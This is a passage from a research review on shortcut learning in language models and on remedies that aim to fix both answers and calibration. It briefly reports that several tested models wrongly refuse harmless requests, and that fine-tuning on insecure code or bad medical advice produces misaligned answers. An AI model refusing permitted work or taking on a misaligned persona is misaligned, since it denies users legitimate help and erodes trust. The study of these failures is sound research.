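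Much of this gap comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates. A model that failed on a template will often fail again when a few words change, whatever the reason for the first failure. The samples may also be tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's four scores with familiar templates (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are all multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o or Llama 4 was trained on FlanV2, and that they tested no reasoning models.

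### "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect"

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks. One chunk might train a model to write code, and another to correct mistaken users. Each chunk also has incidental patterns, such as a typical phrasing, and the model can learn to produce the chunk's behaviour in response to those patterns.

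When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in 2025, replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It evidently had the right sum but contradicted the user anyway. Murray and colleagues tested Haiku on a grid of small sums, and it rejected most of them. The exceptions included sums of two equal numbers and sums in which the first number was twice the second. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently.

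They also asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The correct answer to all the questions in the table is yes.

| Question | Share of "No" answers |
| --- | --- |
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

This is close to an ideal test for an irrelevant cue, because changing how the question is written, but not its meaning, takes the answer from always wrong to always right. The cue itself remains unclear. Murray and colleagues found no rule of grammar or formatting that separates the two groups, and it is difficult to think of one that would separate "Is it correct that" from "Is it true that".

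The study doesn't report the model's probabilities, but repeated answers give a rough estimate. If Haiku answers "No" 20 times out of 20, the probability of that answer is very likely above 86%, because a lower probability would produce 20 straight "No" answers less than 5% of the time. A confidence check based on agreement between repeated answers would therefore have rated this wrong answer as completely certain.

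### How the search for failures works

Murray and colleagues found such cases with SURF, an automated search that needs only a model's answers. The researchers first describe an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then works as follows:

1. Start with a large list of attributes that a prompt can have, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers extracted theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open chat model.
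2. Pick up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt with all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model under test. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the unwanted behaviour. A score above 70 counts as an unambiguous failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to pick attributes for the next round.

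For instance, if three kept prompts score 90, 80 and 30, an attribute that the first two share gets a weight of 170, and one that only the third has gets 30. The next round will pick the first attribute almost six times as often as the second, so the search gradually concentrates on the kinds of prompt that cause trouble.

The researchers ran it for five behaviours: answering with unnecessary code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics where it doesn't belong, wrongly contradicting the user, and refusing a harmless request. For each model and behaviour, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts that led to a failure.

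| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Ignoring distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Misplaced mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

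These percentages are failure rates on the 75 worst prompts the search could find, not in ordinary use. With the typical settings of 360 prompts a round, 20 rounds and 15 parallel searches, the search goes through up to 108,000 prompts. Even a model that wrongly refused only one in a thousand of them would fail on 108, more than enough to fill all 75 places and give a score of 100%.

Differences between models are more informative because the same search was run on all of them. The search easily found wrongful refusals in GPT-5.1 and found almost none in Claude Opus 4.5. But a low score could also mean that the search was poor at finding that model's weak spots.

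The failures persist when the prompts are reworded. In nine of these experiments, Murray and colleagues took the 45 worst prompts, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. On average, the models generally failed tens of percent of the time (less for mathematics), and rewording lowered the rate only slightly. Many of the prompts therefore produce a failure on some attempts and a sensible answer on others.

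It is less certain whether a surface cue causes each failure. One prompt the researchers found was a list of suggestions like "If it's sunny, go for a walk", and GPT-5.1 answered with a Python program. The repeated "if" is a plausible cue. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a son locked in his room as a riddle about a donkey. But the researchers couldn't see which feature of a prompt triggered a commercial model's behaviour, and because their rewordings kept the substance of the prompt, they probably left most cues in place. Failing to notice distress may also be poor judgement about priorities rather than a shortcut.

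The tests accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the long instructions that companies add in their chat products. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions for Claude, the search found far fewer failures, and those were harder to reproduce. Users of the Claude app would presumably have seen these failures less often.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

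The developers of Tülu 3 published all its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look there for the origin of its failures. Their second tool, TURF, picks out the feature that makes an answer bad, finds the 1,000 most similar features among the answers in the fine-tuning data, and counts the features that the corresponding prompts share.

Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a prompt merely uses formal language. According to TURF, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also named its own developer, Ai2, as the maker of other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in the data were about the model's identity, but they were apparently enough to teach it to link any question about a model's maker with the answer "Ai2".

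These counts only show which features might be responsible. They don't correct for how common a feature is in the rest of the data, so a common feature can get a high count without being responsible. Two experiments in which researchers changed the prompts are more convincing.

Murray and colleagues' first test concerned a dataset of mathematics problems that makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. In this dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to make up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to problems from another source without changing the mathematics, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

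The second experiment used 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The researchers put them in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:", but didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less and often gave a single word instead of working through the problem. Its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed on the same reformatted questions. If the new format had made the questions harder, Qwen2 should have done worse too, so this is good evidence that Tülu 3 learned a shortcut from its own training.

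It is also a warning about the remedy of step-by-step reasoning. A cue can determine whether a model reasons at all.

### Changing the training data

Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against false assumptions. Around 250 of them ask when somebody invented something they did not invent, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to deny true claims in this form as well, and said that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause of this failure by training new models.

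The researchers varied how many of these denials the models saw and how many correct answers to true questions of the same form. Removing the denials made the new models reject fewer true claims, and so did adding the correct answers. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as the developers wanted. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts lowered the rate of wrongful denials further, which suggests that different parts of the data reinforce one another.

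These results closely resemble those for BERT. Denial was the right answer to every training question of this form, so the form alone predicted the answer, and counterexamples weakened the link. Murray and colleagues point out that NLI has a definition of when "entailment" is correct, whereas post-training data usually shows that a behaviour is sometimes right without showing where it stops being right. For example, a model doesn't learn when to refrain from pushback by seeing only examples of good pushback.

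Neither greater size nor further training reliably stopped models from relying on surface cues. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Murray and colleagues measured three learned patterns, including very short answers to questions in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed the patterns most consistently, but all three sizes had clearly learned them. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the Llama 2 models because the training data are known. It gives no sign that larger models are more prone to shortcuts.

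Tülu 3's developers fine-tuned it on examples, then trained it on comparisons between pairs of answers, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The last two stages strengthened some of the patterns and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. The model still invented Python output after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The experiments with altered training data left out the full reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how well a fix made during fine-tuning would last through later training.

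### Cues in human preferences

Training on human preferences can introduce additional surface cues. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chat model. If people tend to prefer long answers, the reward model can predict their choices partly from length, and the chat model may learn to write long answers whether or not the length helps.

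Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each item has a chosen and a rejected answer. They ran UNMASK, up to its correlation test, on each of the benchmark's six parts:

- In the part on staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns were something other than particular words, mostly the length and formatting of the rejected answer.
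- In the part on safety, an apologetic refusal always went with the same outcome, and its odds ratio was 161.
- In the part on ties, length had an odds ratio of 2.0, although the designers had tried to make this part neutral.
- In the parts on mathematics and factual accuracy, the patterns included a teacherly opening and the use of headings.
- In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

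The apologetic refusals show that even a very large odds ratio doesn't prove a pattern is spurious. Refusing is often the correct response to a dangerous request, so a refusal is fair evidence of a good answer there, though the apology shouldn't matter. Headings are a clearer example of a spurious pattern, because they have no bearing on whether a statement is true.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model or chat model in this part of their work. RewardBench2 is a test set, so its patterns don't show what any model learned in training. But because of these patterns, a reward model could get some items right by using length or layout, which makes a high score on the benchmark weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears.

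### Models of late 2026

The commercial models in these studies are at least a generation old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 prompts that people find easy, some in text only and some with images. The prompts come in families of four, each with a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

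The questions are easy for people, but they are not a random sample of easy questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6%.

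A gap like this could come from the models' dependence on exact wording or from occasional random errors. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would get all four versions right in one pass with probability 0.97⁴, or 89%, and less often over several passes. Unlike the HANS templates, the variations by Kelly and colleagues also weren't designed to make a known cue point to the wrong answer.

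Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so at most 27% came from problems with language. If that share also holds for the five best models, they made other errors on at most about 1% of the prompts. Longer reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with images. On short, simple questions in text, the best current models are far more reliable than those Yuan and colleagues tested.

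A test of this size could still miss a cue that only rarely misleads a model. If a model failed on one prompt in a thousand, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no such failures in 544 independent prompts. SURF searches up to 200 times as many prompts and concentrates on the ones that cause trouble, so it is much better suited to finding rare failures, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet them.

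## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and does it correct the confidence?

Remedies for shortcut learning differ mainly in how much someone must know about the cue in advance. The best-tested ones require a known cue. Others lower the model's confidence on training examples that a shortcut could solve, and most methods published in 2026 try to work without a named cue. Researchers usually judge a remedy by the model's accuracy on examples where the cue misleads, which shows whether the model makes fewer shortcut errors but not whether it is less confident in the errors that remain.

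### Letting a weak model take the easy examples

If researchers know the cue, they can train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that sees nothing else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use such a model to keep the main model from learning the shortcut. Their simplest method is a product of experts:

1. Train the bias-only model. For word overlap in NLI, this is a small linear classifier that receives, for example, the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise.
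2. Train the main model on the full texts, but multiply its probability for each label by the bias-only model's probability. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1, and compute the loss from the result. Only the main model changes in this step.
3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

If p_k is the main model's probability for label k and b_k the bias-only model's, the combined probability is

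p_k · b_k / (p_1 · b_1 + … + p_K · b_K)

Suppose the bias-only model gives every pair with complete word overlap a 90% probability of entailment and a 5% probability of each other label. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. The table compares an entailed pair with an exception whose correct label is neutral. As in the calculation for gradient starvation, the push on the model's scores is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.

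| | Entailed pair | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model's probability for the correct label | 33% | 33% |
| Combined probability for the correct label | 90% | 5% |
| Push in standard training | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Push with the product | 0.10 | 0.95 |

In standard training, an exception and an entailed pair initially have equal influence on the model, so the far more numerous entailed pairs dominate. When the main model's probabilities are multiplied by those of the bias-only model, each exception has almost ten times the influence of an entailed pair. Learning the overlap rule then does little to improve the combined prediction, because the bias-only model already applies that rule. For the combined prediction to be right on the exception, the main model must give neutral more than 18 times the probability it gives entailment.

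In principle, this should also correct the confidence. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, and all labels are equally common, the main model learns the probability of each label given everything except the cue. In the earlier example, the main model would ignore the nine-to-one odds from "not" and give contradiction a probability of 25% instead of 75%. The 25% figure is right only for data in which "not" no longer predicts the label.

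The independence assumption can fail, as Clark and colleagues showed by adding an extra token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of examples the token indicated the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it was random. A second token at the end marked which case applied, but the bias-only model received only the first token. When the first token was random, the label it indicated should have received an average probability of 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution. A variant in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example raised the average to 34.5%.

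On HANS, the product raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. The variant with learned trust kept BERT's MNLI accuracy but reached only 64.0% on HANS. A simpler method, which weights each training example by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, had the highest HANS accuracy at 69.2%, with 83.5% on MNLI. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. They did not measure calibration on HANS.

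The method lowers accuracy on MNLI because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced most of the drop to these examples. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, BERT regained its accuracy on MNLI, but its performance on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

### Refitting the last layer

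A fine-tuned network may still represent the intended feature internally but give the cue too much weight in its last layer. If so, there is no need to retrain the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose this procedure:

1. Fine-tune the network in the standard way.
2. Take a small set of labelled examples and sort them into groups by label and cue, such as toxic comments that mention a religion and harmless comments that mention one.
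3. Discard examples at random until all groups are the same size, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Freeze everything except the last layer and fit that layer again on the balanced set.

For a BERT classifier with three labels, the last layer has 768 weights and one constant per label, or 2,307 numbers. Refitting it is logistic regression and takes very little computing time. The balanced set should consist of examples the network has not trained on, since Kirichenko and colleagues report much worse results when they reuse training data. The network may have memorised the training examples that don't fit the shortcut, in which case the last layer could classify them correctly from details specific to each example instead of the intended feature.

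Their main evidence that networks retain the intended feature comes from image classifiers, but they also report good results on text, including a clear gain for the worst group on MNLI. In a later comparison, described below, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the method worked well on toxicity but did not improve accuracy on HANS.

This method may also improve the model's confidence estimates. It fits only a few thousand parameters to fresh examples, which leaves less room for memorising than fine-tuning a whole network, so the probabilities should be closer to the true ones for balanced data. But Kirichenko and colleagues judge the method by worst-group accuracy, which depends only on the model's answers, not its confidence in them.

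*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) intervenes earlier, during fine-tuning. Singh trains two linear probes on a model's internal activations, one for the task label and one for the cue. The absolute cosine of the angle between the two probe directions measures how entangled the label and cue are. It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. A penalty in the loss discourages entanglement. The method needs a balanced set of examples labelled for the cue, so it can't find an unknown shortcut.

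Singh fine-tuned two language models, each with about a billion parameters, on data in which the cue matched the label 99% of the time. One cue was capitalisation, with negative film reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The penalty raised accuracy without the cue from 69.6% to 79.6% in Llama 3.2 and from 61.2% to 71.2% in Gemma 3. When the cue was word overlap in MNLI, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% in Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% in Gemma. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence. Each also comes from a single random seed, so the results need replication.

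The penalty did not help with a third cue, a speaker label at the start of the review. Singh attributes this to the cue's near-zero entanglement and considers the cue less harmful. But Llama's accuracy with and without the cue differed by about 30 points, twice the gap for word overlap. Low measured entanglement therefore does not guarantee that a model is free of shortcuts. Singh also evaluated accuracy rather than calibration.

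### Editing the training examples

Another remedy is to change the training data. In counterfactually augmented data, people make a small edit to an example that changes its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. Most of the text is the same in both, so only the edited words can explain why the labels differ. The edits in UNMASK, by contrast, removed a cue while keeping the label.

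Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on such data often disappoints. If a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something," an annotator might change "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. A model trained on this pair learns to rely on the verb, but it also learns to ignore "two", because that word appears with both labels. The number still matters, since changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false.

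In a linear model, if the edits change every feature that determines the label, the model learns to give the spurious features no weight. If they change only some, the model can't distinguish the remaining relevant features from spurious ones and drops them too. When the edited features carry too little of the total signal, the model performs worse than it would have without any edits.

The same thing happened with RoBERTa. Joshi and He sorted existing edits of SNLI by type and trained on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows percent accuracy on different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

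| Training data | Word replacements | Insertions | Number words | Negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each kind of edit improved scores on that kind but lowered them on the other kinds shown. Training on insertions, for example, reduced scores on negations by 14 points. Models did better on MNLI when the same number of training examples covered more kinds of edit, so the improvement seems to come from variety.

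Annotators also have habits when they edit examples, and Joshi and He found that the edited NLI data strengthened two of the cues it should have weakened, word overlap and negation. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples improved generalisation no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on challenge examples. If an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data, though they remain useful for testing. Both studies base these conclusions on generalisation, so they don't show whether edited data would improve calibration.

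### Lowering confidence without changing answers

Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, is meant to change only the model's probabilities, whereas the methods above are meant to change its answers. After training, developers divide the model's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

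If a model gives entailment a score of 4 and the other two NLI labels scores of 1 and 0, its confidence in entailment is 93.6%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 73.6%. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the model gives the same answer and every shortcut error remains.

With two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If the model was more confident in a shortcut error than in some correct answer, it will still be more confident in the error after scaling. A developer who withholds the least confident tenth of the answers will therefore withhold the same ones as before.

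A temperature that corrects confidence on one dataset can also leave it far too high or too low on another. The T5 model of Chen and colleagues was overconfident by 8 points on MNLI and by 37 points on HANS. As a rough estimate, if the task had two labels and every answer had the average confidence, a temperature of about 1.6 would correct the confidence on MNLI but leave it at 83% on HANS, still 28 points too high. Correcting it on HANS would take a temperature of about 12, which would lower the confidence on MNLI to 56%.

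### Softer targets for easy examples

Developers can avoid this problem by applying a different temperature to each training example, and doing so before the model has finished learning. Utama and colleagues call their version confidence regularisation:

1. Train a model in the standard way. This is the teacher.
2. Train a bias-only model, and let β be the probability it gives to the correct label of a training example. A high β means that the cue is enough to solve the example.
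3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
4. Train a new model of the same type to reproduce these softened probabilities.

With p_j for the teacher's probability of label j, the softened target is

s_j = p_j^(1−β) / Σ p_k^(1−β), summed over all labels k

This is equivalent to dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature of 1/(1 − β). For example, "The lawyer was encouraged by the actor" entails "The actor encouraged the lawyer." If the teacher's scores for this pair are again 4, 1 and 0, and the bias-only model gives entailment 80%, the temperature is 5 and the targets are 50%, 27% and 22%. If β is close to 0, the teacher's 93.6% for entailment stays almost unchanged.

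Like temperature scaling, softening keeps the order of the labels, but it can change the new model's answers because it affects what the model learns. If a model starts at 33% for each label, a target of 50% gives it a push of 0.17, while a target of 93.6% gives it a push of 0.60. Easy examples therefore lose influence relative to the exceptions but still contribute something, which helps explain why accuracy on ordinary data doesn't suffer as it does with a product of experts.

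Softening raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on MNLI at 84.3%. In the same study, a product of experts made about the same gain on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Softening did less well for the question-pair dataset QQP, where word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training examples. On PAWS, the challenge set for QQP, it raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product of experts reached 49.9%, but its accuracy on real duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with 91.0% for softening.

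Du and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on word statistics, replaced the bias-only model with the shortcut score described earlier, here called b and scaled to between 0 and 1. They soften the teacher's probabilities with the same formula, using b in place of β, and name the method LTGR. The loss mixes the true label y with the softened target s:

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, p) + α · H(s, p)

H is the cross-entropy between a target and the new model's probabilities p, and α is 0.8. For an example with the highest possible score, the softened target assigns a probability of one third to each of the three labels. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/3, or 47%. Raising that probability further increases the loss, whereas in standard training a higher probability for the correct label always lowers it.

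The table gives percent accuracy for BERT, averaged over three runs. The hard MNLI pairs are those a classifier can't solve from the hypothesis alone. For the last row, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores among the training examples.

| Method | MNLI | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 |
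| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |
| LTGR with shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |

LTGR gains 5.9 points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, but it still gains 3.1 points without information about which examples contain shortcuts. Similarly, Utama and colleagues found that training a new BERT on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities raised the HANS score by 3.3 points, compared with 8.0 for the full method. A good part of the improvement on HANS therefore apparently comes from learning from a teacher's probabilities, even without adjusting them for shortcuts. On the hard MNLI pairs, however, giving each example the right score clearly matters, since shuffling the scores made the model worse than standard training.

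Considerable reliance on cues remains. An accuracy of 58% on HANS is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the experiment with the planted quotation mark, LTGR raised DistilBERT's accuracy from zero to only 30% on contradictions and 18% on neutral pairs.

### Did the confidence improve?

Utama and colleagues give the most direct evidence on this question. On MNLI, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0 percentage points for ordinary BERT, 7.7 for the product of experts and 5.4 for confidence regularisation. The product-of-experts variant with learned trust was slightly worse than ordinary BERT, at 9.9. These figures are for data like the training data, where temperature scaling might have achieved as much, but Utama and colleagues don't make that comparison.

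For out-of-distribution data, they show only a histogram, which covers the HANS pairs where the hypothesis is a string of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. Their model is less confident on these pairs than ordinary BERT, and its more confident answers are more often right, so its confidence is more informative in a case where the cue misleads. But they report no ECE on HANS. The histogram also leaves out the pairs where the hypothesis does follow, and a model that had become unsure about every pair with high overlap would be too cautious on those.

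Du and colleagues designed LTGR to prevent overconfidence, but they report only its accuracy, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They give one example of its effect on confidence, a sentence pair about a vacant lot that the model correctly labels as entailment. Its confidence in that label was 100% before LTGR and 99% after. One example proves little, but it shows that softening the training target doesn't guarantee a modest probability.

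### Using cues that software has found

Once UNMASK, the automated procedure described earlier, confirms a cue, its code can sort the training examples into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to apply several known-cue methods to the same tasks. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The weighted product also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue.

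| Method | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | 71.8 |

The best method differs between the two tasks. Last-layer retraining is clearly ahead on CivilComments, where it lowers average accuracy by only 1.6 points. In these experiments it did not improve results on HANS, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network's last layer can't correct for grammatical patterns that are spread over three labels. The balanced groups may also be part of the reason. UNMASK's overlap cues include pairs that share only half their words, so the groups may contain few sentences like those in HANS, where the overlap is complete.

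RoBERTa's results follow the same pattern. The weighted product raises its score on HANS by 4.1 points, and last-layer retraining raises its score on CivilComments from 55.7% to 72.1%. The automatic groups thus work about as well on CivilComments as the hand-labelled ones of Kirichenko and colleagues, for which Ravuru and Srivastava cite 70.1%. This is a practical advance, because labelling hundreds of thousands of comments by the groups they mention is expensive.

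Better cues didn't help every method, though. The product of experts reached 69.3% worst-group accuracy when Ravuru and Srivastava gave it a plain list of words that predict toxicity, mostly insults, but only 66.0% with UNMASK's cues. For all eight identity groups, UNMASK's cues weakened the link between the group and toxicity, so the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mention the group but missed more toxic ones. Which error is worse depends on what the classifier is for, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off.

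The comparison measures accuracy. Kina and Petersen's X-ray classifier was overconfident when the cue was present and underconfident when it was absent, which suggests next checking the average confidence and accuracy of each group before and after the treatment.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning

Two methods from 2026 look for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a network's weights. Both use singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest.

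Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, keep only the largest components of the difference, and add these back to the original weights. This requires no further training. They tested the method on three chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets, including MNLI, FEVER and CivilComments. They measured reliance on the cue by the gap in accuracy between examples that follow it and examples that contradict it. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the gap shrank by 23% to 68%, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Keeping random components, or only the smallest ones, worked less well on CivilComments.

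Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, and the operation itself uses no labels. But they chose what share of the components to keep, between 5% and 20%, by looking for the largest reduction in the gap, and measuring the gap requires knowing the cue. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut a model uses would have to guess how many components to keep.

Some of the benefit may also come from simply undoing the fine-tuning. In one test, Sun and Troitskii added a marker only to negative film reviews, and the fine-tuned model scored just 51% when the marker no longer helped. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose to 87%, the level of the original model. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect on the natural datasets comes from undoing the fine-tuning.

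Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead target the largest component of the fine-tuning update. They argue that when all the training examples share an unwanted property, such as a malicious persona, that property dominates the update and lies in this component. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find the component at each site in the network, discards the result, and fine-tunes again from the start. In the second run, it removes the part of each gradient that points along that component. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first axis, the model learns from (0, 4).

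The model keeps whatever it learned along this direction in pretraining, which may be useful for the task. Besides the earlier results on insecure code and political leaning, GRASP reduced the misaligned answers of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice to about a fifth.

The two papers give contradictory advice to developers who don't know the shortcut, since one would delete the smallest components and the other the largest. Both could be right about their own cases, because a persona is present in every example of insecure code, while a cue like word overlap is present in some examples and has exceptions. But then a developer needs to know what kind of shortcut to expect. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the largest component and judging whether it represents something unwanted.

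Neither set of results shows whether the model's confidence was corrected. Sun and Troitskii report accuracy and the gap, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues count misaligned answers regardless of how certain the model was. Shrinking an update might well lower a model's confidence, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

### Correcting single answers

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, correct a model's answers as it produces them, without changing its weights. They asked chat models whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. The patient's gender should not affect the answer for these diseases, given the rest of the record. Yet changing one gender word altered Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

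Their method reads off, at each layer of the network, how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". It then compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method reinforces it.
- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has hardly grown, the method pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, it changes nothing.

On the 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and spoiled 1.3% of the right ones. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method uses no information about gender, so this is some evidence that it can reduce reliance on a cue that nobody has specified. The success is modest, since more than a third of the hypertension answers still changed with the gender word. The models answered from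 a prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, so the source of the cue is unknown.

Unlike temperature scaling, which divides the scores, steering adds a number to the gap between the two answers' scores, so it can reverse an answer. If "Yes" is 0.5 behind "No", it has a probability of 38%. Adding 2 puts "Yes" 1.5 ahead and raises its probability to 82%. Sakib and colleagues tuned the strength of the steering by its effect on answers, so there is no particular reason to expect 82% to be the right figure. They counted the answers that steering corrected or spoiled, but did not test the calibration of the new probabilities.

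### Does training for consistency reinforce a shortcut?

Other methods train a model to give consistent answers, for instance by generating several answers to a question and fine-tuning on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. These methods require no labels and no knowledge of the cue, but they seem risky because a shortcut can produce wrong answers that are both stable and confident.

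Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with deliberately induced faults. To induce one of these faults, a shortcut, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which mentioning the ambiance was correlated with certain ratings. They then reversed the correlation in the test.

Despite its title, the paper reports no sign that consistency training systematically reinforces this shortcut. With the five methods that generate new training answers, the shortcut became weaker in about half of 173 runs and stronger in the rest, as expected by chance. The other two methods train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. The one that matches the model's answers across the two prompts reduced errors by an average of 13.2 points, while the one that matches its internal activations increased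 errors by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant in 20 runs.

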